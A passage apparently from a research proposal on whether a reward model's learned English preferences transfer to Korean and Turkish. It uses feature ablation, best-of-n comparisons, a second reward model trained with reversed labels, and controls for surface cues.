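Suppose the feature closes 60% of the score gap between better and worse answers in English, 50% in Korean and 5% in Turkish, while random features close about 5% in every language. This would suggest that the reward model uses the feature in English and Korean but not in Turkish. Setting the feature to zero in the better answer should then lower its score in English and Korean. Native speakers could also compare best-of-n answers selected with and without the feature, to check whether it changes the answers people receive as well as the scores.

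The experiment still needs a way to separate learned preferences from the base model's knowledge. Researchers could train a second reward model on the same English answers, but reverse the preference labels for one quality on which reasonable people differ, such as whether an answer makes a recommendation or only sets out the options. Both reward models would start from the same base model and train on the same text. If one scored recommendations higher in Korean and the other scored lists of options higher, the English preference labels must have caused the difference.

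An unlisted cue that accompanies recommendations in the English data could produce the same reversal. People who have not seen the English pairs should therefore write the Korean ones, and each recommendation should appear in several styles. If the reversal persists across those styles, and changing the feature in each model shifts the models' Korean scores in opposite directions, a surface cue is an unlikely explanation.
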